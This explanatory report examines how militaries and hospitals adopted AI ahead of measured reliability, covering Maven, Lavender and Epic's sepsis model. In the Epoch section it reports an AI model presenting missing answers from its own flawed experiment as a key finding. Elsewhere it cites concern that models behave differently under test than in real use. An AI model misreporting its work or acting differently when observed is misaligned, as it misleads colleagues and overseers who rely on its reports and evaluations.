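# Why institutions adopt AI in a field before tests show it is reliable there

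## What does it mean for adoption to run ahead of measured reliability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of armed forces, hospitals, courts and financial firms. The speed at which these institutions adopted AI varied, and did not always match the evidence that the systems worked. Some adopted a system after successful trials, while others did so despite poor results or before anyone had run a trial that resembled the job. In other cases, institutions were slow to adopt AI even after good evidence that it worked.

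*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic system. Each reports that the system is right for 94% of its own patients. Hospital A introduced the system through a randomized rollout, so it can compare results with and without it. It also records every case in which a clinician overrules the system and monitors changes in performance over time. At Hospital B, clinicians began using the system where they found it helpful. Only Hospital A can defend its decision to rely on the system, because Hospital B has no evidence beyond the 94% figure.

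### Adoption, reliability and the gap between them

Adoption means an institution's use of an AI system in its real work, and it comes in degrees. In a trial, staff try the system on a limited scale and could easily stop. In occasional use, some staff use it when they choose. The highest degree is routine use that other work depends on. For example, if a hospital plans its nursing shifts around a model's forecast of admissions, switching the model off would disrupt the wards.

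Published adoption figures rarely separate these grades, and they vary widely with the definition used. In one study, 18.7% of US hospitals had adopted AI tools by 2022, while in another, 65% used predictive models in 2023. A single year of growth is unlikely to explain the difference. A manager whose hospital's records software calculates risk scores could honestly answer no to a question about AI and yes to one about predictive models. Both percentages also count a hospital with one model on one ward the same as a hospital that runs dozens.

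Counts of individual users don't measure institutional adoption. In *International AI Safety Report*, a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. That total can include a lawyer who asks a chatbot about a statute at home, even if the lawyer's firm hasn't adopted AI.

Measured reliability is how often a system performs correctly and consistently in tests that resemble its intended work. The reliability gap is how far the reliability shown by tests available at the time falls short of what a use requires. If a court needs a transcription system to get 99% of names right, and tests on court recordings have shown 95%, the gap is four percentage points. If the tests had shown 99.5%, there would be no gap, and a court that still typed everything by hand would be lagging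 behind the evidence. If nobody has tested the system on court recordings, the gap is unknown.

Srivastava and Sah put a closely related idea into a formula. They write Conf(D | E) for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that a body of evidence E lends to a decision D, such as deploying a model. They write τ(D) for the confidence that the decision demands. An organization should go ahead only when

Conf(D | E) > τ(D).

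The threshold rises with the harm a mistake could do, so a system that guides treatment needs stronger evidence than one that sorts email. Srivastava and Sah think that when the evidence falls short, organizations tend either to deploy too much and accept an unmeasured risk, or to invest too little and forgo an unmeasured benefit. The formula helps organize the question more than answer it, since it comes with no fixed thresholds and no single method for calculating the confidence.

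### Measuring a predictive system

The way to test an AI system depends on what it produces. Predictive AI produces a score, label or forecast, such as a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a borrower's risk of default. Generative AI produces text, images or code, such as a draft of a clinical note. Predictive systems are usually easier to test because testers can compare the output with what happened.

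Two basic measures of a system that checks people for a condition are sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged. A nurse who wants to know how likely a particular alarm is to be right needs a third measure, positive predictive value. This is the share of the system's flags that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

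If 1% of 10,000 patients have a condition, a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of those 100 patients and misses 10. If its specificity is also 90%, it wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,900 patients without the condition, producing 990 false alarms. Staff therefore receive 1,080 alarms, about 8% of which are correct. The table repeats the calculation for a more common condition and for a more specific detector, again with 10,000 patients.

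| Share of patients with the condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The first two rows describe the same detector. If its developer tested it on a group in which one patient in ten had the condition, half of its alarms were right. At a hospital where one patient in a hundred has the condition, only 8% of its alarms will be right.

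A detector with a value of 8% can still be useful. A flagged patient is about eight times as likely as the average patient to have the condition, and only 10 of the 8,920 patients without a flag have it. Whether this justifies 990 false alarms depends on whether they lead to something minor, such as a second look at a chart, or something serious, such as an arrest or a missile launch.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can hide these differences. The detector in the worked example is 90% accurate. A device that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate on the same patients but would find none of the sick ones.

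Evaluations of predictive models often report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC covers every possible alarm threshold at once, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but a hospital cannot work out from the AUC alone how many false alarms its staff will face at the threshold it picks.

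Each of these numbers describes a system's performance on one set of data. Developers normally hold back part of their own data for testing. This catches a model that has memorized its examples, but not one that relies on local habits, such as the way one hospital's doctors order blood tests. External validation means testing the system on data from places or times other than those used to build it, ideally by someone other than its maker. For a hospital about to buy a model built elsewhere, this is generally the most informative test short of trying the model on its own patients.

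### Accuracy and consistency

A generative AI model can also answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Average accuracy does not measure consistency, which is whether a system gives the right answer every time a task or a close variant of it comes up. Two chatbots could both answer 97% of questions correctly but differ in consistency. One might always fail on the same 3% of questions, while the other has a 3% chance of failing on any question each time it is asked. If a tester asks every question four times, the first chatbot gets 97% of the questions right on all four tries, but the second does so for only about 89% (0.97⁴). Staff can learn which questions not to give the first chatbot, but the second one's errors follow no pattern they could learn. Errors also build up when a job has several steps.

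*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers in November 2026, is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for scoring and comparing systems. It measures both accuracy and consistency with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 models on them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly across repeated runs, those five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. With retries allowed, the same models could solve every family, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so every time. Some smaller and faster models were far less consistent, and one scored only 18.6%.

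These scores don't measure error rates in ordinary work, because the exam leans toward known weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an office that uses a model only for text might see fewer failures. The gap between two scores for the same models on the same material is more useful. The best models scored 97%, which a buyer could easily take to mean "almost always right", but they made at least one mistake in about one in seven of these families of easy questions.

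### Testing AI on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models' ability to do a job more directly than short questions with clear answers can, by giving them its own staff's work. In one round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the background a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

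In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders held AI output to the standard for employees. The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The unmet requirements could also be the most important ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models, which would have misled any colleague who trusted the write-up.

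*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports that Epoch again tried six models, including newer ones, and none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch is a single small employer with unusual work, so its results are weak evidence of how the same models would do in a bank or a court. But they show that a general benchmark score can reveal little about a specific job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, so an employer who relied on that index would not have expected the 17-point difference.

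Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. Benchmark designers often want to track progress from one model to the next, which does not require a comparison with people. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and AI developers sometimes train their models to do well on the test. Some benchmarks are also bad. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed a batch of them in October, it verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

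### Three kinds of missing evidence

Critics often complain that an institution adopted AI "without evidence". The phrase can refer to three quite different situations.

Sometimes an institution adopts a system even though it did badly on tests that resembled the work. A firm that replaced its researchers with one of the models in Epoch's trials would be doing this. It would at least know roughly how large its reliability gap was, and it could try to justify the decision, for example by arguing that mistakes do little harm or that someone will check each output.

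In other cases no relevant test existed. Hospital B, for example, has only one accuracy figure, which cannot show whether patients do better with the system than without it. Srivastava and Sah argue that most organizations deploy AI without recording the data that would later show what difference it made, and that by the time someone asks, the evidence cannot be recovered. A system deployed this way may be excellent or harmful, and a lack of reported failures does not show which if nobody was in a position to notice them.

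The gap is hardest to spot when a system has good test results for a different use, because the institution can point to a real and impressive number. For example, mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, an older benchmark of very difficult academic questions, according to The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), and a high score is almost no evidence of skill at customer service or project management. The mismatch can be much subtler, as with the detector in the table, which was in effect tested for one group of patients and then used on another. Even a test that copies the real job closely may mislead, because AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues. They worry that dangerous abilities could go undetected, but a model that behaves differently under test would also make checks of ordinary competence less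 reliable.

### Choosing the right comparison

The reliability gap also depends on how much reliability a use requires. It rarely makes sense to require perfection, because people and the older tools that AI replaces also make mistakes in the same work. Exam grading is a well-studied example. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on exams that an AI conducts by chat, reviews some of the research on human examiners. In a British clinical examination for doctors, differences in how strict the examiners were changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In another study, 28 graders of computing coursework showed almost no agreement despite sharing a marking guide, and they were inconsistent even when they marked their own batch again. Although the paper defends its own AI system, it concludes only that any examiner, human or AI, needs validation.

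An AI examiner whose quirks changed one result in 50 would halve this source of error compared with the human examiners in the British study. An institution that demanded perfection would turn down that improvement. But an AI examiner could do more harm than human examiners even at the same error rate, because its errors may be less varied. Human examiners err in different directions, so a candidate who meets a harsh one may meet a lenient one next time, whereas a single AI model used at a hundred medical schools could repeat the same mistake at all of them.

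Benchmarks can understate what AI can do too, particularly for newer models. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional did. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the increase may come from better software around the model, in which case a low score partly reflects the test setup. The choice of tasks can also lower scores. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. The average score therefore excludes this success.

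This is why the definition of the reliability gap includes a date. If a hospital bought a weak model in 2023 and the supplier replaced it with a much better one in 2026, the 2026 model's test results cannot justify the original purchase. A bad result for the 2023 model is also a poor reason to refuse the 2026 model, which needs its own test.

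## How fast have militaries deployed AI, and what have tests of it shown?

The fullest public record of a military adopting AI concerns Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, now has more than 100,000 users and helps commanders choose targets in war. In the nine years since the project began, only a handful of figures have become public on how often the software recognizes objects correctly. Much of what outsiders know comes from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who did hundreds of interviews for a 2026 book on the project. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, points out that the Pentagon classifies Maven's budget and has for years exempted the project from freedom-of-information requests, so there is little independent evidence to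 compare with Manson's account.

### From watching video to choosing targets

In the 2010s, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel working at the Pentagon, proposed having software review the footage first. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, and in a demonstration, the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration was crude, but it impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. He approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

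The team met that deadline in Somalia, where special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it with a contractor's help. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, and it still spread to more than 60 sites in 2018. The military thus adopted Maven before it was reliable, although the stakes were fairly low while the software only drew an analyst's attention to part of a video.

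Google, an early partner in Maven, did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company, for a platform that would show Maven's detections on a map beside other intelligence, which became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a force that deploys at short notice, began testing it for targeting. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send Ukrainian forces the locations of possible Russian targets. According to Kraus, the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

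### What goes in, and what people decide

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how the platform works. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Data relevant to a strike can include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to consult many of these on separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places.

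Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that might be a target, and an analyst reviews the label. A user can then select a target and see which aircraft or other weapons could strike it, ranked by factors such as time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch its effects from the same screen. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. They answer questions in plain English, look for patterns among thousands of detections and suggest courses of action, but they do not find the objects in the images.

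In principle, Maven's software marks and recommends, while people confirm the labels, choose the targets and approve each strike. How much time they have to check is a separate problem. No single number could describe Maven's reliability, because its steps can fail separately. A source may be out of date, a yellow box may surround the wrong vehicle, or a language model may summarize a report badly, and testing one step does not measure the reliability of the others.

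The components of a military AI system also change. Anthropic's Claude has powered the language-model functions, and US forces were still using it in the Iran war after a 2026 dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Any model that replaces it will need its own tests, however well Claude performed.

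### Users, money and the war in Iran

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that in May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a specialty. A year later Maven had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September.

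That is a fivefold rise in 16 months, or a doubling about every seven months. Mazol linked the latest growth to the war in Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. But the number of users had already grown two and a half times in the eight months before January, so the war seems to have sustained a rise that was well under way. The counts do not distinguish a targeting officer who depends on Maven all day from someone who opens the map once a month. Every combatant command uses the system, which is better evidence of institutional adoption. NATO bought its own version in 2025, and the Marine Corps expanded its licensing across the service on October 1, 2026, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

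The known sums are large, but they measure different things. The spending limit on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*, reported a further funding instruction from the Pentagon's leadership in August.

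Accounts of Maven sometimes give two dates for when it became a "program of record", a formally approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, because the dates belong to different programs. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), says the agency, which analyzes satellite and other imagery, took over the imagery side of Maven in January 2023. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* says that part, known as NGA Maven, received the status on November 7, 2023. In March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered that the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays NGA's detections along with much else, become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on September 30. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described this as an instruction, and whether the Pentagon met it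 is unconfirmed. The status secures long-term money but does not certify accuracy. Tens of thousands of people already used the Smart System when Feinberg gave the order.

CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. This meets the definition of adoption given earlier, which is routine use that other work depends on.

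Officers choose some of the targets for the first day of a planned campaign in advance, so the totals do not show how many strikes would have been impossible without Maven. They also do not show how many of the 13,000 targets were what the military believed them to be. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterward. The higher figure is many times the average number of daily strikes, which suggests that something other than the supply of possible targets now limits the pace of bombing.

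### What the accuracy figures show

The best-known comparison of Maven with people dates from early 2024, when Bloomberg reported that analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures describe the models of that period, and they don't include how often the software mistook a bus or a tractor for a tank, which a commander would also want to know.

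Manson gave the magazine The Wire China a fuller account of how the models failed in unfamiliar places. Maven's early training footage came largely from the Middle East. When the military used the models in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, the models could not recognize objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. They also could not tell working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage after a strike. External validation is meant to reveal such failures, which in Ukraine emerged during a war.

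The response was quick by the standards of military purchasing. The Maven team gathered satellite images of the column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain their models. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the retraining happened overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both accounts may be right, since a company can rerun its training in a night but collecting new images takes weeks. By May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine. Manson does not give the retrained models' scores.

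Detecting ships has also proved difficult. In 2023 the team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with one camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking. Some of the people Manson interviewed think weaker performance would be acceptable in a war at sea, because civilian ships would have had time to leave and anything still in the area would probably be hostile. In effect, they argue that the system can be less reliable at sea than in a city. That is true only if civilian ships have actually left, and friendly ships would still be at risk.

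The evidence is thin partly because the Maven team found accuracy hard to measure. According to Manson, the team lacked a baseline for how well people did the same work, which makes the 84% figure unusual. Team members also objected that comparing people and software on the same images misses the software's main advantage, its ability to search far more territory than any analyst could. The labels on the images were also often poor. Volunteers from the armed services labeled inconsistently, and some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the pictures. Developers use labeled images both to train a model and to check its answers, so careless labeling can make both the model and its test results less reliable. NGA now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone.

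No newer overall accuracy figure appears to be public. Officials more readily discuss speed. Discussing unclassified progress with The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, NGA's director said latency had improved by 80% in a year. Latency is the delay before the software produces its detections. The military may well have classified accuracy results that are much better than the old ones, so outsiders cannot tell how large the reliability gap is today.

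| Period | Deployment | Public evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Somalia, then more than 60 sites | More than half of detections wrong |
| 2022 | Targeting support for Ukraine | Scores of 10% to 30%, then an improvement of unstated size |
| 2024 | Contract for thousands of users at five commands | About 60% on tanks, against 84% for analysts |
| 2026 | More than 100,000 users and the Iran war | No overall figure |

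### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

Supporters of Maven usually cite a different kind of result, a reduction in the staff needed for targeting. The 18th Airborne Corps developed the Smart System through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that progress from simple simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on interviews and a visit to one of these exercises. It reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff and that many consider the most efficient in US military history.

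This is an impressive gain in speed and staffing, but the comparison leaves out how often either cell picked the wrong object. A cell of 20 that worked as fast as the old one but made twice as many mistakes would look just as good. The project's leaders also had an incentive to focus on efficiency, because General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, held them to account for the efficiency of targeting.

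The exercises were still better than much of the testing that AI systems receive. Developers and soldiers worked together in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise that quickly showed what had gone wrong. Once, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. A supplier who tested only on stored images might have missed the problem. But a firing range cannot reproduce the conditions of a crowded city, and soldiers may not notice every failure.

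### The dispute over Maven's value

CSIS concludes from this record that Maven addresses three old weaknesses: too few analysts for the data, sensors that could not share information, and a slow path from finding a target to striking it. It also argues that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence for speed, from Scarlet Dragon to the opening day in Iran, is fairly strong. For the quality of judgment, it relies on the system's design, in which analysts validate the labels, and gives no error rates.

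The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, argues that the Pentagon is expanding its use of AI faster than the safeguards and outside oversight that could catch errors and protect civilians. The lack of public accuracy data supports the criticism about oversight, but it cannot show that Maven makes more mistakes than the methods it replaced.

Those methods also killed civilians. Kraus recounts a US drone strike, carried out without Maven, that killed ten civilians during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. A member of the Maven team later claimed that better AI on drone feeds would have saved them. Nobody can test that claim, but software that detects people whom tired analysts miss could plausibly prevent some errors. Kraus also raises the opposite possibility, that efficient targeting leads commanders to order more strikes. If 5% of 100 daily strikes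 hit the wrong target, that is five mistakes a day. If AI cuts the rate to 2% but raises the number of strikes to 1,000, that is 20. Supporters and critics could both be right about such a system, since it would make a smaller share of strikes go wrong but cause more mistakes overall. The public does not have Maven's error rate or the rate before it was introduced.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials reported that it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In March, *The New York Times* reported that a US military inquiry had reached the preliminary finding that American forces struck the school by mistake while attacking a neighboring naval base. According to the inquiry, the target coordinates were based on outdated data from when the building belonged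 to the base.

US forces used Maven to help strike targets that day, so many people suspected that AI had selected the school. The preliminary findings point to old data as the cause. Neither they nor the general reports of Maven's use establish whether the software displayed, ranked or recommended the building, or whether a language model played any part. Minab is therefore not a proven AI error, though the findings about old data do not rule out AI involvement.

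The reported cause does show the limits of the accuracy figures above. An image-recognition model could identify every building correctly and still leave this mistake uncorrected, because the mistake was in the record of what the building was for. To catch it, someone would have to test the whole process, including how old the records are and whether anyone compares them with recent images.

### Israel's Lavender system

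The most disputed case outside the United States involves predictive AI and has a reported accuracy figure. In April 2024 the online magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

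According to the investigation, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then approved wide use of the system about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023. If this account is right, the army did have a test result, and the dispute is over whether 90% was enough. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, the system marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. Any strikes at their homes would also have endangered their families and neighbors.

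Even that estimate depends on the 90% figure being accurate. The sample measured how often Lavender agreed with the army's own view of who counted as a militant, and one officer said that the data used to train Lavender had included civil defense workers. The estimate would also change with the score at which the system marks someone. An army that wants more targets can lower that score, and a larger share of the people added will normally be misidentified.

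The Israeli army rejected the account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the requirements of international law. The journalists relied on anonymous witnesses, and the army has not released records that would let others check its denial. The reported 90% figure therefore comes from one side of a dispute, and nobody outside the army has been able to repeat the test.

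### Who tests military AI

In the United States, independent checks on new weapons depend heavily on the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress set up in 1983. The office oversees trials in which troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop any work the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. The memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave the Pentagon seven days to notify everyone outside the 30 remaining posts. Hegseth said the office had been slowing the delivery of weapons and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

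The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects a year later. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare group shrank from 19 posts to 4, then recovered only to 5. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some programs were removed because they had been canceled or merged, and others because oversight was judged no longer necessary.

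Staff told GAO that they now had more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws. They also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route. Their office had just lost most of its posts, which may have influenced their views, but GAO itself concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. The findings cover weapons in general, so they are only indirect evidence about Maven.

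A second office, the Pentagon's Responsible AI division, is meant to speed up AI adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department counted 378 uses of AI that month. Three people could not examine all of those closely, and they are not expected to, because the individual services do most of the work. GAO still found problems with staffing and coordination. A strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026 made speed the priority, with a 30-day rule for deploying new models and a board to remove barriers.

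Researchers outside the military have also published few tests of language models for defense. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* found that the number of studies benchmarking language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% concerned defense, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biosecurity. The count came from a simple search of a public archive, so it leaves out classified tests, and it does not cover computer vision, which is central to Maven. Still, it suggests that an officer will find little published research on how well a language model interprets a commander's orders or revises an assessment when new intelligence arrives.

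CSIS, which is building its own set of defense benchmarks, recommends more "uplift" studies, in which people do the same task with and without AI. A targeting study of this kind could count wrong identifications as well as measure the time and staff needed. Researchers could run one during Scarlet Dragon, because the organizers of an exercise know what each practice target is.

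## How fast have hospitals deployed AI, and what have tests of it shown?

American hospitals disclose far more about their use of AI than the Pentagon does. The American Hospital Association surveys them every year about their software, and outside researchers can test many of the products on patient records.

### Predictive models in the patient record

Most hospitals run predictive AI inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief based on survey data, found that 71% did so in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. More than nine in ten of these hospitals used it to forecast how inpatients would fare, such as whether they might develop sepsis or fall. Administrative uses grew fastest. The share using it to simplify billing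 rose from 36% to 61% in a year.

Adoption was uneven. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, but only 37% of independent ones did. Among hospitals that used Epic, the largest EHR company, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with other suppliers. EHR companies often supply models with their software, and four in five hospitals with predictive AI used at least one model from their EHR company.

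There is no good reason to think that hospitals gave up predictive AI on a large scale, although the next survey seems to show a decline. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 57% of hospitals used predictive AI inside the EHR in 2025. The 2025 survey asked separately about tools that run outside the EHR, and including them brings the figure to 69%. The analysis also counted "don't know" as a no, whereas Chang and colleagues had left those answers out.

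### How many hospitals test their models

Two widely quoted sets of figures suggest that local testing rose sharply in a single year. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that in 2023, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias, such as more false alarms for one racial group than another. The federal brief's figures for 2024 are 82% and 74%.

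Most of the jump comes from defining testing differently. The survey asked each hospital what share of its models it had evaluated. The 82% and 74% include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models, while the lower figures for 2023 closely match the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of them. Chang and colleagues report both measures for both years.

| Hospitals with predictive AI that tested | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
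|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of their models | 80% | 82% | 73% | 74% |
| All or most of their models | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |

Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share that test any of their models barely changed on a comparable measure, but those that test now test more of them. About 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI, and 71% of those tested most of their models for accuracy, so roughly half of all US hospitals did both.

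Independent hospitals test their models the least. In 2024, only 41% of those with predictive AI had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 31% for bias, compared with 76% and 62% of hospitals in larger systems. Government-owned hospitals and customers of the smaller EHR companies were also well below average. In *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, University of Minnesota, 2025), Paige Nong, who led the study of the 2023 figures, said that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that developers may have designed for very different patients. If so, these hospitals have the greatest need to test models on their own patients, even though they are the least likely to do it.

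Nong's team also found that hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risk were more likely to test them than hospitals that used models for billing. The researchers suspected that managers wrongly saw administrative uses as low-risk. All these answers come from the hospitals themselves, and a hospital that ticked "evaluated" did not have to report what it found or whether it changed anything.

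### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a hospital model that spread ahead of its evidence is Epic's sepsis prediction tool. Sepsis kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Early treatment saves lives, so even a few hours' reliable warning would be valuable. Epic released its model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. The software regularly recalculated a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold the hospital had chosen. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

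The first prominent external validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), came three years later. University of Michigan researchers ran the model on 38,455 hospitalizations from late 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63, well below Epic's range and not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, Epic's sepsis model missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, which gives a sensitivity of 33%, according to a summary posted by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. The model still raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

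Epic objected in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians would otherwise have missed. This is a fair point, because an alarm is most useful for cases staff don't already know about. But those patients were about 7% of the sepsis cases, and the model flagged roughly 6,900 hospitalizations to find them, or about 38 for every additional patient caught.

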